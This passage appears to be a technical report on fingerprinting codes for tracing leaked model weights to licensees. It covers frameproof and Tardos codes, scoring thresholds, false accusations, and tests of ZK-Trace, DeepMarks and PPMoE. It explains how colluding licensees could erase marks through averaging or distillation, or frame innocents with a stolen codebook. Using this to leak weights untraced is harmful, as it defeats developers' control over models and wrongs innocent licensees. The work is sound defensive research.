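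They attribute the fall in the innocent figure to the larger pool, which is likely to contain a closer match. Cleaner readings probably also account for much of the fall. The codewords use lopsided probabilities, so two of them differ at only about 26% of positions on average, and random reading errors push that figure towards 50%. An average innocent recipient should disagree at about 33% of positions with the smaller pool's error rates and about 29% with the larger pool's. The leaker remained easy to distinguish in both pools.

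In the larger pool, an innocent recipient's codeword agreed with the leaked copy at about 75% of positions. In the earlier example with 128 evenly random bits, an innocent codeword had only a 6.4-in-a-billion chance of agreeing that closely. A judge told only that a licensee's codeword "matches at 75%" could not tell whether that score was ordinary for an innocent recipient or overwhelming evidence against the licensee.

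## Frameproof codes and how colluders can build an innocent recipient's mark

The false matches described so far are accidents, but colluders can also assemble an innocent recipient's codeword on purpose. A stricter threshold does not protect that recipient, because a complete match passes any threshold. The developer has to choose codewords so that colluders cannot combine their own to produce someone else's.

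### What colluders can change

A recipient with one copy cannot tell which of its numbers carry the mark, but two recipients can find parts of their marks by comparing files and seeing where they differ. Boneh and Shaw considered this attack on software, documents, music and video in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* (1998, first presented in 1995). They assumed that colluders can change a codeword only at positions where their copies differ, which researchers call the marking assumption. Anthapadmanabhan and Barg explain in *Randomized Frameproof Codes* (2008) that colluders cannot find the mark where their copies agree, and do not want to damage the content by changing it blindly. Experiments are needed to determine whether the assumption holds for model weights.

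Suppose two colluding recipients hold the codewords 001 and 110. These differ at every position, so the colluders can choose each bit freely and produce all eight three-bit words, including 101. If 101 is a third recipient's codeword, they can frame that recipient.

Now suppose the three codewords are 100, 010 and 001. The holders of 100 and 010 both have a 0 at the last position, so they cannot change it. They can produce 000, 100, 010 and 110, but not 001. The other two recipients are also safe from being framed, since each has a 1 where both of the others have a 0.

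With more than two symbols, the words colluders can build also depend on what they can write at positions where their codewords differ. *Wide-Sense Fingerprinting Codes and Honeycomb Arrays*, Panoui's doctoral thesis, compares several possibilities. If three colluders hold 10021, 20221 and 20021, their codewords differ at two positions. They can produce four words if they must reuse their own symbols, and nine if they can write any of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. If they can also make a position unreadable, they can produce sixteen. In PPMoE, the mixture-of-experts scheme described earlier, colluders could probably reuse one another's symbols and blank out positions by deleting experts. Writing a symbol that none of them had received would be harder, because they would lack its package of weight changes. With binary marks, reusing symbols and writing any symbol amount to the same thing, because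 two copies that differ at a position already show both symbols.

### The definition of a frameproof code

Boneh and Shaw called a set of codewords frameproof if no coalition up to a given size can produce the codeword of anyone outside it. Blackburn (2003), in *Frameproof Codes*, gives the definition that mathematicians now commonly use. Let C be the set of all codewords and P the set held by a coalition. The coalition's descendants, desc(P), are all the words whose symbol at each position matches that of at least one member. The code C is c-frameproof if, for every coalition of at most c members,

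desc(P) ∩ C = P

In other words, the only codewords the coalition can produce are its own. One can check this by confirming that each codeword, compared with any c others, has a position where its symbol differs from all of theirs. Boneh and Shaw also allowed colluders to write other symbols or erase them, but for binary codes the two definitions agree.

Codewords drawn at random can easily fail this test. PPMoE's codewords have sixteen positions, and for simplicity this example assumes that the four symbols are equally common. At each position, the chance that an innocent licensee's symbol matches at least one of two colluders' symbols is 1 − (3/4)^2, or 7/16. The chance of a match at all sixteen positions is about 1.8 in a million. Among 10,000 licensees, a given pair therefore has about a 1.8% chance of being able to produce some innocent licensee's exact codeword. Three colluders could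 produce about 1.6 such codewords on average.

### How long the codewords must be

Blackburn shows why protection against larger coalitions requires longer codewords. Divide the positions of a codeword into c groups of nearly equal size. In at least one group, the codeword must have a combination of symbols that no other codeword has there. Otherwise, for each group, the colluders could find a recipient with the same symbols, and these recipients, c of them at most, could assemble the whole codeword. Let ℓ be the number of positions and q the number of symbols. The largest group has ⌈ℓ/c⌉ positions, where the brackets mean rounding up, so it allows at most q^⌈ℓ/c⌉ combinations. Chee and Zhang, in *Improved Constructions of Frameproof Codes*, quote the resulting limit on the number of recipients N, which Staddon, Stinson and Wei proved:

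N ≤ c(q^⌈ℓ/c⌉ − 1)

With sixteen positions and four symbols, the limit is 131,070 recipients for coalitions of two, 12,285 for coalitions of three and 1,020 for coalitions of four. A developer with 10,000 licensees therefore could not protect them all against coalitions of four with codewords of this form.

More symbols per position would help. Blackburn describes a construction that works when q is a power of a prime number and is at least ℓ. The developer assigns each recipient a different polynomial with k = ⌈ℓ/c⌉ coefficients, and the recipient's codeword lists the polynomial's values at ℓ fixed points. The arithmetic uses a finite field, a number system with exactly q elements. Any two of these polynomials agree at no more than k − 1 points. Therefore c colluders cannot assemble an outsider's codeword, because at least one of their own codewords would have to match it at k or more positions.

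With sixteen positions, sixteen symbols and k = 4, this construction gives 65,536 codewords and protects outsiders against coalitions of five. In PPMoE it would require 256 packages of weight changes instead of 64, and the developer would still have to tell sixteen symbols apart in a damaged copy. *Near optimal constructions of frameproof codes* (Liu, Ma and Shangguan, 2024) determines, for any fixed c and ℓ, the value that the ratio between the largest possible code size and q^⌈ℓ/c⌉ approaches as the number of symbols, q, grows.

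When the number of symbols is small compared with the coalition, the cost rises faster. Dalai, Della Fiore and colleagues (2023), in *Bounds and Algorithms for Frameproof Codes and Related Combinatorial Structures*, prove that if q is at most c, frameproof codes exist with a length on the order of

(c²/q) log N

and that no code can be shorter than this by more than a factor of about log c. Doubling the size of the coalition therefore makes the codewords roughly four times as long, while squaring the number of recipients only doubles their length.

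The developer could need fewer positions if colluders were weaker. For example, if they averaged their copies, a symbol that only one of them held might be lost. *Quantitative frameproof codes and hypergraphs* (Zhong, Huang and Zhang, 2025) studies coalitions that can produce a symbol only if at least s of their c members hold it. For large alphabets, this restriction raises the exponent in the maximum number of codewords from ⌈ℓ/c⌉ to ⌈sℓ/c⌉.

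Further training can erase key-response pairs, so colluders may be able to remove a pair even if all of them have it, which the definition above does not allow for. An outsider is then safe only if its copy contains a pair that none of the colluders' copies contains. A set of assignments with this property is called a cover-free family. According to *Improved upper bounds for wide-sense frameproof codes* (2024), if there are fewer than about 0.86c² pairs, such a family cannot have more recipients than pairs. To protect against coalitions of 34, a developer with 1,000 recipients would need at least 1,000 pairs, and could get the same protection by giving each recipient one private pair. Erdős, Frankl and Füredi conjectured that the 0.86c² threshold can be raised to at least (c + 1)². *The asymptotic Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture* (2026) settles a weaker version for large coalitions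 but leaves the exact one open.

### A leaked copy with nobody's codeword

Colluders can get an outsider accused without reproducing the outsider's codeword. Suppose three recipients hold 100, 010 and 001. The first two can together produce 000, which differs from each of the three codewords at one position. A developer that looks for the nearest match finds a three-way tie, and if it picks one at random, it accuses the innocent holder of 001 a third of the time.

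With other codewords, the innocent recipient can be the only nearest match. Suppose the codewords are 11000, 00110 and 00001. These are frameproof too, because each has a 1 where the others have 0. But the first two recipients can produce 00000, which differs from each of their own codewords at two positions and from the third recipient's at only one.

The developer could accuse a recipient only when every symbol matches that recipient's codeword. If the code is frameproof, the coalition is no larger than expected and the developer reads every symbol correctly, this rule never accuses anyone outside the coalition. But colluders can escape it by producing a word that belongs to nobody. To catch them, the developer needs a code with stronger properties, and researchers have defined three main kinds. The examples in the table all assume a coalition of at most two recipients, who can use only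 the symbols in their own codewords.

| Type of code | What a coalition cannot produce | Example that fails the next row's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Frameproof | An outsider's codeword | 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 |
| Secure frameproof | A word that another coalition with no members in common could also produce | 100, 010, 001 |
| Identifiable-parent | A word for which the possible coalitions have no member in common | 000, 011, 102, 220 |
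| Traceability | A word that is at least as close to an outsider's codeword as to every member's | |

In the first example, the word 0000 could come from the first two recipients or from the last two, so a developer that read it could not rule anyone out. In the second example, two coalitions with no members in common can never produce the same word, but any two of the three recipients can produce 000, so no recipient belongs to every coalition that could have produced it.

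In the third example, which Panoui takes from earlier work, the developer can identify a guilty recipient with certainty. If the holders of 011 and 102 produce 001, the holder of 011 must have taken part, because only 011 has a 1 at the last position. A search for the nearest codeword would not single out this holder, because 001 differs from both 011 and the innocent 000 at one position.

Panoui proves that each condition in the table implies the ones above it. A traceability code is an identifiable-parent code because the codeword nearest to the colluders' word belongs to every coalition that could have produced that word. Any coalition without it would have to include an even closer codeword. An identifiable-parent code is secure frameproof because coalitions that could produce the same word always share a member, so they cannot be separate. A secure frameproof code is frameproof because,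 if a coalition could reproduce an outsider's codeword, that outsider would be a separate coalition of one that could produce the same word.

The stronger conditions are harder to meet. A code guarantees traceability against coalitions of c if any two codewords agree at fewer than ℓ/c² positions. Some colluder must agree with the leaked word at ℓ/c positions or more. An outsider agrees with each of the c colluders at fewer than ℓ/c² positions, and so with the leaked word at fewer than ℓ/c. In the polynomial code with 65,536 codewords, any two agree at no more than three of the sixteen positions. This guarantees that the nearest match is guilty when there are two colluders, whereas the same code is frameproof against five.

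### Why no code always identifies a guilty recipient

The guarantees of identifiable-parent and traceability codes hold only if colluders must reuse their own symbols and there are more than two symbols. Boneh and Shaw proved that with binary marks, no code can always identify a guilty recipient if there are at least three recipients and two may collude.

To see why, take any three codewords and write down, at each position, the symbol that at least two of them have. For 11000, 00110 and 00001, this majority word is 00000. Any two of the three recipients can produce it because, at each position, at least one of them has the majority symbol. They use that symbol where theirs differ and leave the other positions unchanged.

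A developer that reads the majority word therefore cannot tell which two of the three recipients colluded. Whichever one it accuses, the other two could have produced the word. Longer codewords do not solve this, since the proof holds for any length.

The proof also extends to larger alphabets if colluders can blank out a position where their copies differ. They leave a blank wherever the three codewords all have different symbols and use the majority symbol elsewhere. Colluders could probably do this in PPMoE, which has four symbols.

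Barg, Blakley and Kabatiansky (2003), in *Digital Fingerprinting Codes*, use the same idea to show how often such a trace can go wrong. If the developer must always accuse someone, it has to accuse at least one of the three recipients with a probability of at least 1/3 when it reads the majority word. If that recipient is innocent, the accusation is wrong at least a third of the time. The argument also works for a coalition of c out of 2c − 1 recipients, where the probability of a wrong accusation in the worst case is at least

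(c − 1)/(2c − 1)

For coalitions of ten, this is about 47%.

A developer that is free to name nobody can avoid these odds by abstaining when it reads a majority word, but then the colluders escape. With a secure frameproof code and coalitions of two, it can still narrow the search. Barg and colleagues show that either all the pairs that could have produced the word share a member, who must be guilty, or the pairs are drawn from three recipients, two of whom are guilty. In the second case, investigators could examine the logs of all three, but the mark alone would not justify a claim against any one of them.

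### Randomized frameproof codes

Two colluders must know the third recipient's codeword to build the majority word on purpose. If the developer has drawn 128-bit codewords at random and kept the codebook secret, the colluders' copies differ at about 64 positions, and they would have to guess the third recipient's bit at each one, with about a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of getting them all right. In Boneh and Shaw's scheme, the developer therefore chooses the code at random, keeps the choice secret and accepts a small probability of error, ε.

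Anthapadmanabhan and Barg apply this relaxation to framing. They call a randomized code c-frameproof with ε-error if, for every coalition of at most c members, the probability that the coalition can produce at least one innocent recipient's codeword is at most ε. The probability is over the developer's secret choice of codebook, and the bound applies to each coalition separately, not to all coalitions at once.

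Suppose 1,000 recipients have random binary codewords and two of them collude. At each position, an outsider's bit differs from both colluders' bits with probability 1/4. The probability that two given colluders can produce a given outsider's codeword of length n is therefore (3/4)^n. By the union bound, 49 positions are enough to keep the probability that they can produce any of the other 998 codewords below 1 in 1,000. The same argument requires 70 positions to show that some code protects every recipient against every pair.

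For long codewords the difference is larger. Anthapadmanabhan and Barg measure efficiency by the rate, which is the number of bits needed to give each recipient a different label, divided by the length of a codeword. For coalitions of two, their randomized codes reach a rate of 0.5, while codes that rule out framing entirely are known to exist at a rate of 0.2075. For coalitions of three, the rates are 0.25 and 0.0693.

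Evenly distributed bits work badly against large coalitions, because ten colluders will have both a 0 and a 1 among them at almost every position. With 1,000 recipients and the same limit of 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 14,100 positions. If each bit is instead a 1 with probability 1/11, an outsider is much more likely to have a 1 where all ten colluders have a 0, and 387 positions are enough. Tardos codes also use uneven probabilities, and they bound the chance of accusing an innocent recipient even when the leaked word belongs to nobody.

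The protection depends on keeping the codebook secret. In the example with 49 positions, on average up to about 376 of the 499,500 possible pairs of recipients could produce some outsider's codeword. Such a pair does not know it can do this, or which of its many possible words to choose, unless it can look up a victim by stealing the codebook or getting help from one of the developer's employees.

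Anthapadmanabhan and Barg also require that, each time someone opens a copy, software check that its codeword is in the current codebook and refuse to run the copy if it isn't. Colluders then gain nothing from a word that belongs to nobody, and the developer can simply accuse the recipient whose codeword it finds. Developers of language models could rarely rely on this check, because a company that runs a model on its own servers could remove it or load the weights into other software.

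Their definition is also stricter than an innocent recipient needs, because it counts every word a coalition could produce, including those it would find only by luck. In the earlier example with sixteen positions and 10,000 licensees, a pair had a 1.8% chance of being able to produce some innocent licensee's codeword. But if the pair mixes its copies without knowing the codebook, the chance that the result completely matches any innocent codeword is only about 2.3 in a million. The mixed copy is still independent of the innocent codewords, so with evenly distributed symbols the earlier calculations of false matches apply to it too. However, mixing lowers each colluder's own score, so the developer may have to lower its threshold to catch them.

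## Tracing codes that bound the chance of accusing an innocent

Majority words make an error-free trace of binary marks impossible, but the binary codes in Tardos (2008), *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes*, keep the risk of accusing an innocent recipient below a limit the developer chooses. Their length is about the square root of that of Boneh and Shaw's codes, and Tardos proved that for reasonable error limits no code can be shorter by more than a constant factor.

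The developer sets one limit, ε, on the chance of naming any innocent recipient and another on the chance of missing every colluder. Blayer and Tassa argue in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme* that the limit on false accusations should be much stricter. In their example, a distributor of films or other data accepts a 75% chance of missing all the colluders, because pirates tend to leak again and the distributor would catch one after four leaks on average. That reasoning suits model weights less well, because a single leak puts the whole model out of the developer's control and there may be no second leak to trace.

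### Drawing the codewords and scoring them

For each position, the developer draws a secret probability p, called the bias, then gives each recipient a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise. To draw a bias, it picks a random angle between 0 and 90 degrees, leaving out a narrow strip at each end, and squares the sine of the angle. This favours biases near 0 or 1, with about 40% falling below 0.1 or above 0.9. As in the randomized frameproof codes described earlier, such biases leave colluders fewer positions they can change.

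When a copy leaks, the developer compares each recipient's codeword with the word it reads from the copy. Let x be the recipient's symbol at a position and y the symbol in the leaked copy. The recipient's score for that position is

(2y − 1)(x − p) / √(p(1 − p))

The developer adds up each recipient's scores for all positions and accuses every recipient whose total exceeds a threshold Z. *Symmetric Tardos fingerprinting codes for arbitrary alphabet sizes* (Skoric, Katzenbeisser and Celik, 2007) introduced this symmetric score. Tardos's original score counted only the positions where the leaked copy had a 1, so it ignored half the evidence.

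Suppose p is 0.1, so that about 100 of 1,000 recipients hold a 1. If the leaked copy also has a 1, those 100 recipients each gain 3 points and the others each lose a third of a point. If the leaked copy has a 0, the holders of a 1 each lose 3 points and the others each gain a third of a point. Sharing a rare symbol with the leaked copy adds nine times as many points as sharing a common one. The developer limits the points a match can add by leaving out a strip at each end of the range of p. With Tardos's settings for three colluders, p stays between 1/900 and 899/900, so no single match adds more than about 30 points.

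### Why an innocent recipient's score stays low

In this example, an innocent recipient holds a 1 with probability 0.1. If the colluders put a 1 in the leaked copy, the recipient's average score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3, which is zero. If they put a 0 there, the signs reverse and the average is still zero. The average squared score is 1 in both cases. The same holds for every bias, so whatever the colluders do, an innocent recipient's total over n positions has mean zero and standard deviation √n.

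The developer also needs to know how often chance will carry an innocent total above Z. Blayer and Tassa retrace Tardos's proof, which uses Markov's inequality. Let S be the innocent recipient's total and E the average over the possible innocent codewords. For any positive number α,

P(S > Z) ≤ e^(−αZ) E[e^(αS)]

Each position multiplies the average on the right by at most e^(rα²), where r is a constant that can come close to 1/2 in codes designed for large coalitions. With r equal to 1/2 and the best choice of α, the limit becomes e^(−Z²/2n). The developer wants this to be ε/N for each of N recipients, so that the union bound keeps the total risk within ε. It therefore sets

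Z = √(2n ln(N/ε))

The colluders cannot keep their scores this low. At positions where they all hold the same symbol, they all gain points. Where their symbols differ, they can choose who gains and who loses, but the distribution of biases makes the expected gains and losses almost cancel. *Accusation probabilities in Tardos codes* (Simone and Škorić, 2011) gives the coalition's expected total as 2/π, or about 0.64, points per position, however it mixes its copies. Over n positions, the average member of a coalition of c therefore expects (2/π)n/c points.

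### How long the codewords must be

To catch colluders, the developer needs their average score to reach the threshold. Setting (2/π)n/c equal to Z and solving for n gives

n = (π²/2) c² ln(N/ε)

The length grows with the square of c because each colluder's expected score falls as 1/c, while the random variation in an innocent recipient's score grows only as √n. Laarhoven and de Weger prove in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) that this length suffices in the limit of large coalitions.

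For three colluders and a total false-accusation probability of 0.001, the formula gives about 614 positions for 1,000 recipients and 920 for a million. Tardos's original formula has 100 in place of π²/2 and rounds the logarithm up, so it gives 12,600 and 18,900 positions.

| Analysis | Number multiplying c² ln(N/ε) | Positions for 1,000 recipients | Positions for 1,000,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
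| Tardos | 100 | 12,600 | 18,900 |
| Blayer and Tassa | 85 | 10,710 | 16,065 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger, any coalition of two or more | 23.79 | 2,958 | 4,437 |
| Skoric and colleagues, large coalitions | π² ≈ 9.87 | 1,227 | 1,841 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger, large coalitions | π²/2 ≈ 4.93 | 614 | 920 |

All the rows assume three colluders and ε = 0.001 for the whole codebook. The last two rows apply formulas for large coalitions to a small one, so they are best treated as planning estimates. Laarhoven and de Weger's leading correction to the constant shrinks slowly as the coalition grows, and still adds about 11% with 1,000 colluders.

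At 614 positions, the threshold is about 130 and the average colluder expects about 130 points, so the coalition's average score passes only about half the time. A developer that wants to catch colluders more reliably needs more positions. With the constant 23.79, the chance of missing every colluder can be limited as strictly as the chance of accusing any one innocent recipient. Laarhoven and de Weger show that 10.89 is enough for a million recipients if the developer accepts missing all the colluders half the time, which shortens the code from 4,437 positions to about 2,031. *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, by Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, had earlier made Tardos's code about five times shorter by setting the two limits separately and assuming that scores follow a normal distribution.

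For small coalitions, the developer can also draw the biases from a short list of values instead of a continuous range. According to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), certain lists are optimal for the symmetric score and allow shorter codewords.

Reading errors lengthen the code further. Karim and colleagues divide the planning estimate by (1 − 2q)², where q is the chance of misreading a bit. If the developer misreads one bit in four, as in the earlier 128-bit example, the estimate rises from 614 positions to about 2,454. For their own system, ZK-Trace, they also calculate firm limits on the chance of missing a coalition. With ten recipients, ε = 0.001 and 15% of bits misread, a 2,048-bit codeword has at most a 0.2% chance of missing every member of a coalition of up to three. The planning formula gives 835 bits for this case.

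Scoring groups of recipients together can reduce the number of code positions needed. Laarhoven and de Weger report that a method by Amiri and Tardos approaches the shortest possible length for large coalitions, 2 ln(2) c² ln(N/ε), or about 172 positions in the example. But with 1,000 recipients, there are about 166 million groups of three to score. *Towards joint decoding of binary Tardos fingerprinting codes* (Meerwald and Furon, 2011) instead describes a step-by-step method that uses the recipients already accused to help find the next. A wrong first accusation can lead to errors in later steps.

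PPMoE's codewords, with their sixteen positions, are far too short for guarantees of this kind.

### Coalitions larger than the developer planned for

The limit on an innocent recipient's score does not depend on the number of colluders. Blayer and Tassa state Tardos's guarantee for coalitions of any size. Even if 999 of 1,000 licensees colluded, the remaining one would have the same protection.

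The developer's ability to catch colluders has no such guarantee. Suppose six licensees collude against the 614-position code, which the developer designed for three colluders. Their expected scores still total about 391 points, but that is only about 65 each, half the threshold. If scores are roughly normal, the trace names each of them less than 1% of the time and usually names nobody.

A breach of the marking assumption has a similar effect. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues use a Tardos code with image classifiers, where the symbols are the labels that each copy gives to a shared set of trigger images. When colluders merge their networks, the result may give a trigger a label that none of their copies gave it. All the colluders then lose points at that position, which makes the developer more likely to miss them. An innocent recipient whose copy happens to give that label gains points there,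 but the average score for an innocent recipient is still zero.

### When the innocent codeword is not independent

All of this protection depends on innocent-codeword independence. As Karim and colleagues state the condition, each symbol in an innocent recipient's codeword must still be an independent random draw with the original bias, given the biases and the word the developer has read.

Theft is the simplest way to break this condition. If someone steals an innocent licensee's copy and publishes it, the leaked word is that licensee's codeword. In the code with 614 positions, the licensee scores about 391 points, which is three times the threshold and nearly sixteen standard deviations above an innocent recipient's average.

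A leaked codebook lets colluders frame a licensee whose copy they never had. Wherever their own copies differ, they use the symbol in the victim's codeword. Three colluders' copies differ at three-eighths of positions on average, which is enough to raise the victim's expected score from zero to n/π, or about 195. The colluders' average score falls from 130 to about 65. With a threshold of 130, the trace would almost certainly name the victim and usually miss all three colluders. A dishonest employee of the developer could cause the same result by giving the colluders just the victim's codeword.

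If only the biases leak, innocent recipients are still protected, because their symbols are random draws that the colluders do not know. But the colluders can see which symbols carry the most points and avoid the ones that would incriminate them. The developer therefore has to keep the biases secret to catch colluders and the codewords secret to protect innocent recipients.

This secrecy could also let a dishonest developer incriminate an innocent recipient. In *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010), only the provider knows the biases. If nobody else has a record of them, the provider could read the leaked word and then write down different biases. Where the recipient and the leaked copy both have a 1, changing the recorded bias from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the recipient's score at that position from 1 point to 3.

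Independence can also break down without theft or an insider. An attacker who can repeatedly submit altered copies and see whom each trace accuses can learn something about innocent codewords. In neural networks, training may also link the copies. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues keep adjusting the trigger images during training to make tracing easier. If a developer tunes the images against every recipient's labels, an innocent recipient's labels may affect how the leaked copy responds to the images.

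The score cannot show whether the codewords were independent in practice, and Karim and colleagues warn that even a valid calculation of the false-accusation risk does not prove that they were. The developer needs other evidence of independence, such as records of who had access to the codebook.

### Attacks that raise the risk of a false accusation

Colluders who know nothing about innocent recipients' codewords can still make false accusations more likely by keeping their own scores low, so that the developer has to lower its accusation threshold.

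Simone and Škorić (2011), in *Asymptotically false-positive-maximizing attack on non-binary Tardos codes*, work out the best way to do this when colluders must reuse their own symbols. Suppose a share s of the colluders holds a particular symbol. For large coalitions, the expected effect on their total of putting that symbol in the leaked copy is approximately

T(s) = [1/2 − κ + s(κq − 1)] / √(s(1 − s))

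Here q is the number of symbols in the alphabet and κ is a setting that determines how lopsided the biases are. At each position, the colluders choose the symbol with the lowest T. In a binary code, κ is 1/2 and q is 2, so the top line is zero and the choice doesn't affect their expected total. With three or more symbols, the choice does affect it. If κ is close to 1/q, the colluders should use the symbol that most of them hold, but at other values of κ a rarer symbol can be better.

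As codewords grow longer, this attack eventually produces the highest possible probability of a false accusation, but at practical lengths another attack can be worse. *False Positive probabilities in q-ary Tardos codes* (Simone and Skoric, 2012) compared five attacks while keeping the chance of missing the colluders about the same. In nearly all cases, the most dangerous was either minority voting, in which colluders always use the symbol that the fewest of them hold, or the attack that minimises the coalition's total.

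Larger alphabets still help the developer by shortening the code. With the best settings, *Accusation probabilities in Tardos codes* puts the coalition's expected total at about 0.8 points per position for three symbols and 1.4 for ten, compared with 0.64 for two. If scores follow a normal distribution, the required length is inversely proportional to the square of this total. The example with three colluders and 1,000 recipients then needs about 390 positions with three symbols and 130 with ten. These savings hold only if the colluders cannot write symbols that none of them received.

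In a binary code, the colluders can change the shape of the distribution of innocent recipients' scores, but not their own expected total score. If they put a rare 1 in the leaked copy, most innocent recipients lose a little and a few gain a lot. If they put a common 0 there instead, most gain a little and a few lose a lot. The average and standard deviation of innocent scores are the same in both cases, but the rare symbol makes very high innocent scores more likely.

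### A bound for the word that the developer reads

A developer can protect innocent recipients against the worst possible word by raising the threshold. Karim and colleagues calculate this threshold using Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the largest score that a single position can add. *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited* (Oosterwijk and Skoric, 2012) had used the same inequality to simplify the security proofs for Tardos codes. For 614 positions, three colluders and 1,000 recipients, Karim and colleagues' threshold is about 328 points instead of 130. The average colluder, whose expected score is 130, would then escape. The codewords would need about 1,900 positions for that colluder's expected score to reach the threshold.

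The second test that ZK-Trace requires before an accusation avoids much of this cost. It uses Karim and colleagues' Theorem 3. For any positive α,

P(at least one innocent recipient scores above Z) ≤ N e^(−αZ) × M₁ × M₂ × … × Mₙ

Each M is the average of e^(α × score) at one position, taken over the two symbols that an innocent recipient might hold there. Where the leaked copy has a 1,

M = p e^(α√((1 − p)/p)) + (1 − p) e^(−α√(p/(1 − p)))

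Where the word has a 0, the signs in the two exponents reverse. The developer knows the biases and the word, so it can calculate every M exactly. Any positive α gives a valid limit, and a program searches for one that makes the limit small. The program then repeats the calculation with interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors, to confirm that the result is below the permitted risk. The theorem does not require reading errors to be independent, because it applies to the word as the developer found it.

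The limit on the chance of a false accusation can vary greatly with the word in the leaked copy. In an extreme example, all 614 biases are 0.1 or 0.9, and the threshold is 130. If the leaked copy has the common symbol at every position, Theorem 3 limits the chance of accusing any of 1,000 innocent recipients to about 0.002%. If it has the rare symbol at every position, the limit is about 0.7%, seven times the permitted 0.1%. The threshold alone would allow an accusation in both cases, but under ZK-Trace's rule the developer could name a recipient only in the first.

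## How often innocent recipients were named in tests on neural networks

Colluders who hold model weights can average their files number by number instead of choosing between symbols at each position. Averaging requires no training data and little computing power, and the merged classifier worked about as well as the originals in tests by Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues. Whether the marking assumption still holds after averaging depends on where the developer puts the mark.

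In one version of ZK-Trace, each bit is the sign of a weighted sum of some of the model's weights. If the sum is positive in two copies, it is also positive in their average, so averaging cannot change a bit that was embedded correctly in both. Errors arise where a bit was not embedded correctly in one of the copies. Where two colluders' codewords had the same bit, Karim and colleagues read the opposite bit from the merged copy 11% of the time on satellite-navigation data and 14% of the time on photographs. They misread bits in single copies about as often, so most of these errors probably come from the embedding rather than the merging.

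A mark in the model's answers is less secure because a merged network may give a trigger image a label that none of the copies gave it. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, averaging just two copies made most of the triggers useless.

### ZK-Trace's two marks

Karim and colleagues simulated ten monitoring stations by dividing recordings from one measurement campaign among them. The stations jointly trained ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, to classify six kinds of interference. Karim and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

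Before issuing a copy, the developer briefly retrains it to carry the station's secret codeword, either in its weights or in its internal responses to test inputs. The weight mark has 512 bits and is designed for coalitions of two. Each bit is the sign of a different weighted sum of 4,800 scale factors, which are numbers that control how strongly signals pass through the network. The feature mark has 2,048 bits and is designed for coalitions of three. To read each bit, the developer feeds the model a fixed test input and takes the sign of a weighted sum of its internal response. The copy loses about 4.5 percentage points of accuracy with the weight mark and 5 to 6 with the feature mark.

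The main experiment used the weight mark and the full rule for accusations, including the second test described earlier, which limits the risk for the particular word that the developer reads. Karim and colleagues trained 16 sets of ten copies. In each set, they traced every copy and the average of every pair, of which there were 45. They named the leaker for all 160 single copies and a colluder for 712 of the 720 averages. They named nobody for the other eight averages, and never named an innocent station.

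If these 880 traces were independent, the absence of errors would mean that the probability of falsely accusing anyone in a codebook of ten was at most about 0.3% per trace. But traces from the same set share their codewords and training, and treating each set as a single test raises that limit to about 17%. The much lower figure of 1 in 1,000 that Karim and colleagues allow per investigation comes from their theorem, which assumes innocent-codeword independence. The experiment does not test that assumption.

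They also sampled larger coalitions, accusing every station whose score passed the threshold, without the second test. Tracing the weight mark identified at least one colluder in every coalition of two, but in only 15% of coalitions of eight on the navigation data and none on the photographs. For the feature mark, the figures for coalitions of eight were 76% and 100%. Neither mark led to a false accusation at any coalition size. The absence of false accusations for coalitions of eight is weak evidence, since only two of the ten stations were innocent, but the weight mark also produced none in tests with 40 stations.

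When a leaker attacked the mark, the trace usually failed without naming an innocent recipient. Distillation, in which the leaker trains a new network to imitate the leaked one, erased the weight mark every time. It also erased the feature mark unless the new network also copied the leaked one's internal responses. Karim and colleagues report that the trace named no innocent station in the 180 distillation runs they could check.

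### A code that requires exact reading

Karim and colleagues also tested their own version of an older code on the same coalitions, and it named innocent stations in 50% of them. Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar (2018) designed the original code in *DeepMarks* so that each coalition up to a stated size leaves a different pattern when its members average their copies. The developer reads a 1 only where every colluder has a 1, and a 0 everywhere else, then looks for the group of recipients whose codewords would produce that pattern.

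Chen and colleagues give an example with seven recipients. Recipients 6 and 7 hold the codes 1100110 and 1110001, so their averaged copy should read 1100000. No other group would produce this code, so the developer can name both colluders with certainty.

Suppose the developer misreads the second bit and gets 1000000. No pair of recipients fits any longer. But recipients 4, 5, 6 and 7 all have a 1 at the first position, and any three of them, or all four, would produce exactly this word. Each of these groups includes recipient 4 or 5, who are both innocent, so a developer that accuses whichever group fits exactly must accuse an innocent recipient. If it considers only groups of up to two, the size this code is designed for, it finds no match and should name nobody.

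Chen and colleagues read every codeword without error, even after deleting 99% of a network's parameters. They tested small image classifiers, with 31 recipients and a code designed for up to five colluders, and simulated 10,000 random coalitions of each size. They found no false accusations for coalitions of up to five, but some for larger ones.

After training, about one in eight bits of a ZK-Trace codeword is wrong. With errors of this kind, the older code named innocents in 58% of coalitions within its design limit, a higher share than in the sweep as a whole. This may be because smaller coalitions leave more innocent stations to accuse. The figures apply to Karim and colleagues' version of the code, not to the original system. A Tardos code tolerates misread bits better because the developer adds up scores over hundreds of positions, so one wrong bit usually changes a total by only a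 few points.

### Coalitions that leave identical files

With PPMoE, the scheme for mixture-of-experts language models, a model's developer can read the mark in a single undamaged copy without error but cannot always tell coalitions of licensees apart. When licensees average their copies, the developer can work out from the weights what fraction of the coalition holds each symbol at each position. The marking assumption guarantees less, because it lets the developer see only one of the colluders' symbols at each position, which they choose.

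Liu and colleagues tested coalitions of 2 to 100 licensees. In each cell of the table, the first number is the size of the largest coalition in which the developer identified every member in every trial. The second is the size of the largest coalition in which it identified at least one member in every trial.

| Symbols per position | Positions | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
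|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| 4 (default) | 16 (default) | 20 / 30 | 8 / 8 | 5 / 5 |
| 4 | 32 | 64 / 100 | 16 / 20 | 8 / 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 64 / 100 | 20 / 20 | 8 / 8 |
| 16 | 12 | 64 / 100 | 50 / 64 | 20 / 20 |

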